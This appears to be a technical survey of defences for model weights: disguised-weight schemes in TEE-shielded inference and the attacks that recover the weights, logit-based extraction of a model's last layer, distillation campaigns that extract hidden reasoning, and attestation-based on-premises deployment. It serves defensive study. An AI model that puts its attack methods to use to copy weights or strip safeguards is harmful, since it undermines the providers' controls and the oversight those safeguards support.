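| Building block | What the GPU receives | How the TEE recovers XW | What stays visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | The columns of W in a secret order | Puts the outputs back in order | Every column, intact |
| Scaling | Each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each output by that number | The direction of every column |
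| Sparse mask | W with a few entries changed | Subtracts the effect of those entries | All the other entries |
| Low-rank mask | W plus a table built from a few secret vectors | Subtracts a correction built from the same vectors | Everything outside the few directions the mask uses |

This example of the low-rank mask reuses the matrix W = [6 4; 4 6] from the SLIP example. The activation X = (2, 1) is now written on the left, so XW = (16, 14). The secret vectors are a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1). Multiplying each entry of a by each entry of b gives the mask [3 1; 6 2].

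1. The TEE adds the mask to W and gives the GPU [9 5; 10 8].
2. The GPU multiplies X by this matrix and returns (28, 18).
3. The TEE multiplies X by a, which gives 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and then multiplies b by 4, which gives (12, 4).
4. It subtracts (12, 4) from (28, 18) and gets (16, 14).

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this correction takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

The structure that reduces the computation the mask requires also limits what the mask can hide. In the example, twice the first row minus the second is (8, 2) in both W and the disguised matrix, because the mask cancels out. When a matrix has thousands of rows and the mask uses only a few directions, the mask hides very little of the information in each column.

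### Matching columns to a public model

Most of this research assumes that a company has fine-tuned a public model on private data and ships the result with its weights disguised. It also assumes that the attacker owns the machine, knows which public model the company started from, and can read everything outside the TEE.

TransLinkGuard (2024) permutes each layer's weights into their own secret order, and only the TEE can rearrange one layer's output into the order the next layer requires. Soter (2022) multiplies the layers it exposes by secret numbers. TSQP (2025), designed for models with rounded weights, also uses scaling.

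Permuting the columns of a weight matrix changes their order, and scaling them changes their lengths, but neither changes the direction of each column as a vector. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction either, so the private model's columns point almost the same way as the public model's, and an attacker can match each private column to its public counterpart.

*Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025) demonstrated this weakness in five widely used schemes with an attack called ArrowMatch, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues had already found that one of the five, Soter, did little better than no protection.

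*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defense, ArrowCloak, which scales each column, adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each, and then shuffles the columns. Adding the vector changes the columns' directions, and ArrowMatch then did hardly better than an attacker without the weights. LoRO, published the same year, uses only a low-rank mask and changes it regularly.

### Noise from a fixed table

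TransLinkGuard has to hide some activations as well as the weights. If the TEE returned an activation in its new order, the user could compare it with the original and recover the secret permutation. The TEE therefore adds one-time noise before reordering and later subtracts the noise's effect. Calculating that effect takes a full matrix multiplication, as in SLIP.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the delay on a server with an Intel TEE and a data-centre GPU. When the TEE made fresh noise for Llama 3 8B, the first token of the answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds. Memory is also a problem, because the matrix in question takes up 224 MB in each layer and many TEEs on phones and laptops have 128 MB or less.

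As a shortcut, the TEE can store a few random vectors, such as ten, with their effects, and mix them in new random proportions each time it needs noise. With this method, the first token took 3.61 seconds, and output with eight prompts running at once rose from 0.5 to 18.6 tokens a second.

All the mixtures lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space, even though each one looks new. A user who observes enough of the noise can identify that subspace, and the noise then hides nothing outside it. Because the flaw is in the noise itself, an attacker doesn't need a public model for comparison, only the ability to send the TEE inputs of their choosing, which the machine's owner has.

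In a simulation of the protocol, Saini and colleagues recovered the weights exactly. Their copy of Llama 3 8B scored 82.34% on school mathematics, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version. On a single processor thread, recovering one layer's secrets took about 6 minutes for this model and 101 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B. Storing more vectors slowed the attack only in proportion to their number, and a 128 MB TEE can hold at most 56.

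The simulated system was modelled on TransLinkGuard, but the experiment doesn't establish that TransLinkGuard itself reuses noise. Saini and colleagues argue that it would have to reuse noise to run large models at a usable speed. Their result is evidence against reusing noise, but not against fresh noise like SLIP's. Talaria does draw its masks from a fixed table, but it uses them to hide the user's text.

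### The shared direction in ArrowCloak

ArrowCloak disguises each column of the weight matrix by adding a multiple of the same vector. This hides individual columns well, but the multiples form a strong pattern across the whole matrix. Once an attacker filters out this pattern, the columns resemble those of the public model again.

Liu and colleagues used the pattern to match between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in six protected models. They had only the public model and the disguised weights, and made no queries. The attack on BERT-base took 11.5 seconds. These are the results for the three classifiers:

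| Model and task | Original's accuracy | Replica's accuracy | Same answer as the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, 100 image categories | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| BERT-base, positive or negative reviews | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, positive or negative reviews | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.9% |

ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as "learning with errors", a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Proving this would have required showing that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like a learning-with-errors problem. At best, this shows the converse, that someone who could solve learning with errors could break ArrowCloak.

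The numbers in ArrowCloak's equation also violate the assumptions of learning with errors, which requires a random table and independently drawn errors. ArrowCloak derives both from the same private weights. Its designers had checked only that the errors followed the right bell-shaped distribution and were large enough. BERT's errors passed both checks in all 73 protected matrices, but Liu and colleagues still matched every column.

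Using more secret vectors is the natural repair. Liu and colleagues tried it on BERT, whose columns have 768 dimensions:

| Secret vectors in the mask | Replica gives the original's answer | Extra arithmetic in the TEE (all protected multiplications = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% is no better than guessing. But at that point, the TEE needs as much arithmetic to undo the low-rank mask as to run the protected matrices itself, which is no less than the fully random mask it was meant to improve on.

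### A weakness common to all four building blocks

A designer might hope to be safer by combining several building blocks. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gains less than it seems to, because any sequence of the four reduces to

(W + S + L)DΠ,

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. Two permutations in a row amount to a third permutation, for example, and shuffling a sparse mask gives another sparse mask. More rounds of disguise therefore only change the values in this formula. However a designer sets them, the directions of the original columns remain largely exposed.

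To test this, Zhou and colleagues attacked five published schemes and the full combination. Their attacker had the public base model, several differently disguised copies of the same weights, and labelled examples equal to at most 1% of the original training data. The models were an image classifier, BERT-Base, and the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. The language tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a review is positive. The table gives averages over ten combinations of model and task.

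| What protected the weights | Building blocks | Replica's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 91.1% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% |
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling, permutation | 90.3% |
| Full combination | All four | 90.0% |
| Attacker has no disguised weights | – | 62.5% |

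In the last row, the attacker fine-tuned the public model on the same small set of examples. The gap between 62.5% and about 90% therefore shows how much the attacker gained from the disguised weights. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on the sentence task, the replicas scored 88% to 90%, compared with 72% without the weights. For BERT on the same task, they scored 84% to 85%, compared with 46%.

Designers understandably trusted these disguises. An attacker who only fine-tuned the disguised weights scored about 40% on average, lower than one who ignored the weights.

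Providers' usual precaution is to change a disguise's secrets regularly, but Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing them more often can make the weights easier to recover. LoRO and ArrowCloak change their secrets so that observations of one disguise don't accumulate. The weights underneath stay the same, however, so each change gives the user another view of them.

The experiments cover classification, not long answers, and the figures in the table come from a single run per combination. Soter fits the formula, but Zhou and colleagues didn't attack it. These gaps matter little for the general finding because the replicas came so close in every case.

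### Newer defences and what they cost

Zhou and colleagues propose two new building blocks to address the weakness they found. One makes every exposed column a mixture of two original columns, so that no original column's direction is exposed by itself. The other also mixes the rows, which requires the TEE to transform the activations before sending them. Both use matrices with few non-zero entries, so undoing the mixing takes little computation.

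Against these, the same attack produced replicas that averaged 62% on nine of the ten combinations, about what an attacker gets from the public model alone. On some tasks, the disguised weights made the replica worse. The image classifier, for instance, scored 53% with them and 68% without them.

This result is encouraging, but it shows only that an attack looking for surviving columns finds none. Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they claim no general security for it. ArrowCloak had also held up well against the attack it was designed to stop.

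The new disguise runs about as fast as the old ones. In a prototype, one block of BERT took 903 ms, compared with 923 ms for ArrowCloak. The GPU's multiplications took less than 5 ms of the 903 ms. Moving data and work inside the TEE took nearly all the rest, so a better-engineered version might be much faster.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, avoid most of this traffic. Their TEE handles only the input and the output, which means two exchanges per pass however many layers the model has. They can afford fully random tables because they don't undo them between layers. If Qₖ is the secret table for layer k, the GPU receives

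Qₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖQₖ.

The activations arrive as XQₖ₋₁. Multiplying them by the layer's disguised weights cancels Qₖ₋₁ and leaves XWₖQₖ, which is the form the next layer needs. Non-linear steps don't work on numbers mixed in this way, so the GPU converts the numbers into a shuffled and expanded form before each of these steps and converts them back afterwards.

On a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the GPU and was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE. The models ranged from small image classifiers to the largest GPT-2. The disguise makes some models much bigger. One image classifier, for example, grew from 223 MB to 677 MB.

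Amulet also needs new random material for each pass, which took 0.72 seconds to prepare for the smallest GPT-2. The TEE can prepare it while the machine is idle. Mao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on classifying reviews, which takes one pass per review, but generating text takes one pass per token. At the same rate, the preparation for a 500-token answer would take six minutes.

Mao and colleagues present a proof that the user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the model's answers reveal. This claim is too strong as stated, because their random tables contain ordinary numbers between −1 and 1. If every original weight were a thousand times larger, the disguised weights would be too. The disguised weights therefore reveal something about the overall size of the originals, although that alone would not let anyone rebuild them. Hiding the weights perfectly requires remainder arithmetic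 like SLIP's.

*SecureInfer* more cautiously keeps the parts it classifies as most sensitive inside the TEE. With a 300-token prompt, it produced 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 17.40 on the GPU alone and 1.81 in the TEE alone. These speeds are for a four-layer version of Llama 2, whereas the smallest standard version has 32 layers.

*SecureInfer*'s security test is of little help here because the attacker saw only the model's answers, which *SecureInfer* had deliberately altered slightly, and never examined what the GPU receives. The paper is also unclear about how much computation the GPU does. According to the abstract, the GPU runs encrypted matrix multiplications, but the paper's list of components puts the main attention and feed-forward matrices inside the TEE.

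### Models with no public relative

The attacks on permutation, scaling and ArrowCloak all compare the disguised weights with a public base model. If a company trains a model from scratch and never publishes it, attackers have no base model to compare it with. This case matters most for safety, because anyone can already run a public base model without safeguards, and a model fine-tuned from it adds only what it learned in fine-tuning.

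Liu and colleagues attacked a protected GPT-2 using another public GPT-2 that had been trained independently. They matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the replica's accuracy was 51.8% on a task with two possible answers. With the right base model, they had matched every column and reached 91.1%. The attack therefore needs a public model that is a direct ancestor of the private one, or at least a close relative, not just one with the same architecture.

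One test on a small model is weak evidence, but the reasoning behind it is sound, since nothing in particular would make two models trained separately from random starting points develop the same columns in the same places.

Training from scratch doesn't make these disguises safe, though. Saini and colleagues' attack needs no public model, so it would work equally well on a wholly private one if the TEE reused its noise. Zhou and colleagues first remove much of the disguise by comparing disguised copies, and use the public model only in the final part of their attack. They did not test what an attacker could do with the result without a public model.

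A provider could also lose the advantage by publishing one version of a model and then selling a further-trained version with disguised weights, because the published weights are the reference an attacker needs.

### Attaching a safeguard to the TEE

The provider could use the TEE, like SLIP's trusted machine, to count tokens or stop the model when a licence expires. In Amulet, the TEE handles the input and output in readable form, so it could also run a filter. None of the schemes described here includes a filter, and adding one would compete with the model for the TEE's limited memory and speed.

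Protecting refusal training also requires checking the GPU's work, as the newer version of SLIP does. Soter and TSQP include such checks, but Saini and colleagues found that these checks also depend on reused random values and can fail to detect tampering. Zhou and colleagues assume a user who follows the protocol, so their results don't address tampering.

A disguise also has to last, because a break discovered next year exposes every copy shipped this year. ArrowCloak went about a year before anyone published a working attack. That is longer than closed models' current lead over open-weight ones, so even a temporary disguise might protect a model while its abilities are still rare. But someone may have broken ArrowCloak earlier without saying so, so a year is only an upper limit on how long it was secure.

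### Transformed weights without a TEE

TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, doesn't use secure hardware. The provider publishes a transformed version of the model in which the coefficients of a Taylor series replace the feed-forward weights. A Taylor series approximates a function near a chosen point by a sum of powers. Users can run the model and get the same answers, but they aren't supposed to be able to recover the original weights. The sum takes longer to calculate than the original step, and the designers present the slowdown of more than fourfold as a deterrent to large-scale misuse.

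TaylorMLP's designers described these goals informally and supported them with experiments. In 2025, other researchers wrote formal definitions of secure weight release, modelled on those in cryptography, and tested TaylorMLP against them. They found that a user could extract the hidden parameters, so the scheme did not meet even its informal goals.

Even a secure version would let users leave out any filter, as they can with ordinary open weights. The only restriction would be the slower speed, which users with more hardware could offset.

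## Rebuilding a withheld model from its answers

The client gets answers from a model no matter how the provider divides it, and a user who collects enough of them can learn about the part the provider withheld. None of the designs so far prevents this, and SLIP's definition of safety explicitly does not cover it.

An attacker can use a withheld model's answers either to calculate its weights or to train another model to behave the same way. So far, calculation has recovered only one layer of a commercial language model. Training an imitation, called distillation, works much better, and AI companies now accuse competitors of distilling their models with millions of requests.

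### Calculating the weights

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last table of weights, which scores each token in the vocabulary, from two models OpenAI was then selling. The attack was possible because a model produces far more scores than there are numbers in the activation they are computed from. LLaMA 7B, for example, computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers.

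Suppose a tiny model has an activation of only two numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose scores are a, b and a + b. The model can produce the scores (2, 1, 3) or (1, 3, 4), but never (2, 1, 5), because the third score is always the sum of the other two. Any other list it produces is a combination of the first two, as (4, 7, 11) is (2, 1, 3) plus twice (1, 3, 4). All the possible lists lie on a two-dimensional plane in three-dimensional space because the activation has two numbers. In a real model, the number of dimensions that the scores occupy equals the model's width, which is the length of its activations. Saini and colleagues used the same fact against reused noise.

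The scores also reveal the table itself, up to a point. Doubling every weight in the table and halving every activation would leave the scores unchanged. More generally, if W is the table, x the activation and G any invertible matrix,

Wx = (WG)(G⁻¹x).

An attacker can find WG for some unknown G, but not W. Carlini and colleagues show that nobody can recover W exactly from the scores of a standard transformer.

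They tested five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

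OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the full table only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

The rest of each model stayed secret. The last table holds about 0.4% of the weights in LLaMA 65B. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the layers include non-linear steps. They also saw no immediate practical use for the table.

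The attack relied on optional interface features that let users see the probabilities of likely tokens and adjust the scores of chosen ones. Access to both features made the attack ten times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues suggested blocking requests that use both, removing score adjustment, or adding noise to the scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

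If a model is split with a single cut and the server returns only the chosen token, the client receives no scores. The server in Li and colleagues' design returns scores, so a provider that adopted it would reveal information that OpenAI and Google now restrict. Withholding only the last layer would be riskier still. A 2021 method, which Carlini and colleagues compare to their own, extracted a private last layer from a model whose other layers were public.

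### Training a copy on the answers

Someone can distill a model without knowing its weights by sending it many prompts, saving the answers and training another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

They object when competitors do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That was in February. By September, the figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) were much larger:

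| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Other developers report the same problem. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* describes frequent attempts to copy Google's Gemini. The US government also supports the accusations. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. At least one detail looks wrong, because the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

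The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company copied. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Z.AI in one ten-day period, but Z.AI used most of them to clean up data it had already collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly benign data processing like this and that its benefits are very uneven. Distillation can still improve a model enormously at something its developer has no training process for. This case matters most to a provider trying to restrict one dangerous ability.

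### How much ability transfers

A final answer is less useful to a distiller than the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. *Distilling the Essence* (2025) tested this by varying which parts of each training example (prompt, reasoning trace and answer) a student model learned to predict. The student did almost as well when the prompt, the answer or both were excluded, but drastically worse when the reasoning was excluded.

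Anthropic measured how much a distiller loses by having only summaries of a model's reasoning. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site, a model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The article doesn't give the model's score before distillation, so these figures don't show how much of its ability came from Claude.

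Another defence rewrites the trace so that it keeps its information but is harder to learn from. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), this lowered the score of a student model with 32 billion weights on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 54.17 to 46.8. With either defence, the student kept more than 85% of the score it reached with the original traces.

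It is less clear how many exchanges a distiller needs. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it doesn't give the numbers. The distiller's starting point probably matters as much as the number of exchanges. In the SOLID experiments, extra examples barely helped an attacker who started from random weights, whereas the companies Anthropic accuses already had strong models to improve.

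### Countermeasures

Hosted services try to hide their models' reasoning because it is valuable to distillers. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning and encrypts the original. Distillers have responded by getting models to repeat their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that extracted protected reasoning by manipulating the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database.

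许 describes Anthropic's response. New accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way to expose the reasoning. Classifiers block extraction attempts, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September 2026 they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

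Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure is for reasoning tokens, not requests. The figure presumably excludes any extraction that Anthropic failed to detect. The defence was also expensive because Anthropic turned away paying customers who had been using trillions of tokens.

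Limiting each account's requests is less effective against an attacker with many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to match that rate. That many accounts is plausible, since Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 at once. A limit that low would also hinder ordinary customers who use the model for long automated tasks.

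The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. They also report that distillers check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such defences. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

### What a split exposes

Splitting a model makes its reasoning hard to hide. Because every token goes back through the client's layers, the client receives the whole reasoning trace, and the server can't substitute a summary. The provider could run the full model until the reasoning was finished, but the trace is often much longer than the answer, so the client would do little of the work. A TEE that handled the tokens itself, as Amulet's does, could keep the trace hidden and show the user only the answer.

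A U-shaped split also sends activations from the withheld layers to the client. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits of information, whereas an activation of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. Much of the activation is redundant, but it describes the model's internal state at each step, which the token alone doesn't.

The extra information may not help an attacker much. One of SOLID's attackers could train on the outputs of the withheld layers and still recovered almost nothing, but that attacker started from random weights. Nobody seems to have compared distillation with and without activations for an attacker who starts from a strong open-weight model, which is the comparison a provider would need.

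Access to the cut also removes one obstacle to calculating the weights exactly. Carlini and colleagues explain that earlier methods for small networks fail on commercial language models partly because users can enter only tokens. A client in a split can send the server any numbers. Other obstacles remain, including the models' size and attention steps.

Some methods of detecting distillation would still work when inference is split between client and server. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns through network addresses, shared payment methods and accounts that sent requests in coordinated patterns, all of which the provider can observe without reading prompts. But recognising thousands of variations on the same prompt, or an attempt to extract reasoning, requires the text or a classifier that works on activations. Distillation therefore becomes harder to distinguish from heavy ordinary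 use as the split hides more about the prompts from the provider.

### Whether safeguards carry over

A replica can learn only what its training examples contain. Input and output filters, logs and account closures aren't part of the model, so distillation can't copy them. Distillation could copy refusals, but a distiller who collects answers about programming will see few refusals and can delete them before training.

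Developers agree that distilled models mostly lose the original's safeguards, though some say so more cautiously than others. Anthropic said in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says only that distillers can copy a model's abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. Neither of Anthropic's reports compares how often a distilled model and its original refuse harmful requests.

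GLM-5.3 offers some indirect evidence. Anthropic accuses Z.AI of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3's safeguards were much easier to bypass than Claude's. This fits the claim that distillation transfers abilities but not safeguards, though we can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Z.AI's own training. The accusation and the tests also both come from Anthropic.

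A safeguard on the original model can limit what a replica learns. According to Anthropic, Z.AI first tried to distill the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which it considered less protected. A filter attached to the withheld part of a split model could have the same effect.

The protection is incomplete, because general reasoning is useful for dangerous tasks too. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about either subject. A provider can't filter out general reasoning without making the model useless to everyone.

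### Delay rather than prevention

Most individuals who want to misuse a model can't distill it themselves, because distillation takes too much money, time and traffic. But once a company has distilled the model and published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the replica without the original's safeguards.

Providers can identify some distillers from their traffic. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that OpenAI looks for users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But detection didn't always stop the copying. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in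 June that existing defences were inadequate.

Some distillers also obtain answers without sending unusual requests. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. These requests come from real users, so their content would look normal.

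Collecting the data takes little time compared with the lead that providers want to protect. Collecting the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would take less than six days at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Training a replica takes longer, but the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind the closed models in December 2026.

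That lag already includes whatever open-weight developers gained from distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model Raschka ranked as the best open one. Better defences against distillation might therefore lengthen the lag, while a split that gave every client full reasoning traces could shorten it.

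## Running a closed model on a customer's machine under remote attestation

A provider can also run the whole model in secure hardware on the customer's premises. Recent server processors can run an entire virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which can also include recent data-centre GPUs, so one TEE can hold every layer. The customer's data stays on site, no activations cross a network, and the customer can't read the weights. The TEE can also hide the reasoning trace from anyone trying to distil the model.

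Companies already sell closed models that run on a customer's machine under remote attestation. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, when Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing similar for their latest models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a later arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI, and one for speech models between Deepgram and Fortanix. Commercial use has therefore gone further with closed models than with open-weight ones, for which Tse and colleagues found no demonstration of such methods at frontier scale.

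NVIDIA also publishes a reference design for companies that want to deploy closed models this way. Its *Introduction* gives customers three reasons to want the design: protection for sensitive data, less dependence on services that charge by use, and more predictable costs.

### How the provider releases the key

The provider encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file, which is useless without its key. A key broker, a program that holds keys and decides who gets them, releases this key only to a TEE that can prove what software it is running. The exchange has six steps:

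1. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine. As it boots, the hardware hashes the firmware, the operating system and the software that will run the model. These hashes are the measurement.
2. The virtual machine asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys. It can share the public key with anyone, but the private key never leaves its protected memory.
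4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and the public key. The GPU signs evidence of its own state, tied to the same challenge.
5. The broker checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU over an encrypted link.

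If n is the challenge, m the measurement, P the public key and K the model key, the processor sends

Sign(n, m, P),

and if m is on the approved list, the broker returns

Encrypt_P(K).

The measurement stops the customer from adding code that saves the weights to disk, because any change to the software changes the hash. The challenge stops the customer from reusing an old report from a machine that has since changed. Including P in the signed report seals the key to one workload. Otherwise, the customer could obtain a genuine report from an approved machine and have the broker send the key somewhere else.

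### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard for this exchange. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that existing confidential AI protects the customer, whereas the new standard "protects the model from the customer" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

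The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The builder, which owns the model, and the custodian, which runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker must also be configured in advance with which manifest to accept. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, a customer could write a permissive one and sign it with their own keys.

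In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique walks through the standard's public example, which creates a manifest, signs it with both parties' keys and makes two requests to the broker, each with a fresh challenge. The first request presents the approved measurement, and the broker releases the key. The broker refuses the second because its measurement, which represents a modified version of the serving software, isn't on the accepted list.

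The software in the TEE must renew its authorisation under the manifest at a set interval. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and wipe the key. Siddique points out that the standard's Python code can't guarantee on its own that a production system has erased the key from memory. The system also needs a reliable clock, because the customer controls everything outside the TEE and could keep using an expired authorisation if they were able to hold back the clock.

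The public demonstration tests very little of this. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, using invented evidence and a placeholder key, and doesn't load a model or use a TEE. The 91 tests published with it check the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. They confirm that the broker applies its rules correctly but don't test whether the hardware keeps the weights secret.

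OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes only from the standard's designer. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it, a limit that no software test could remove.

### Where to keep the key

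Most of these ideas are older than the manifest. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out principles for a system in which the model's owner, the customer and the company running the hardware don't trust one another. The paper assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, which is the right assumption for a machine on the customer's premises.

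In this design, the program inside the TEE is a generic loader that contains no secrets, so every party can inspect it. The weights and prompts reach it encrypted. The loader may use them only as inference strictly requires, so that it can't leak one party's secrets to another. This rule conflicts with safeguards such as a log of prompts for the provider or a filter that reports suspicious users, because inference requires neither. The design covers only confidentiality and includes no safeguards against misuse by the customer.

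Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key:

| Where the key service runs | Main advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the provider's account with the cloud company that hosts the model | The cloud company may already support attestation checks | Anyone who takes over the account can change the policy and decrypt the weights, as can the cloud company |
| On the provider's own machine | The cloud company can't change the policy | The provider has to build a secure key service and protect its connection over an outside network |
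| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, and some TEEs have no permanent storage |

If a key service relies only on software rules, whoever runs it can technically use the key. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a customer acting as custodian could therefore release the key to any software, so the custodian has to be the provider or someone the provider trusts.

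For the most dangerous models, the RAND Corporation's 2024 security levels effectively require keeping the key inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest connecting the key service only when a machine needs to load the weights, so that an intruder who gained access to the system at any other time could not reach the service.

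### Gemini on the customer's premises

Google sells on-premises access to Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud. One version stays connected to Google and the other is air-gapped, meaning it has no outside connection. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), the air-gapped version became generally available in August 2025, when the connected version was still in preview.

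In the connected version, according to Google Cloud's documentation, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in an exact configuration that Google has certified, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Gemini then runs in confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says these are meant to protect both the weights and the prompts during use. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* states that the customer maintains the hardware and Google manages the software.

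The attestation service exchanges a regular signal, or heartbeat, with Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. A customer who disconnects the machine can therefore keep running the model for at most half an hour. Google could presumably also stop the heartbeat to cut off a customer, though the documentation discusses an interruption only as a fault to report to a Google representative.

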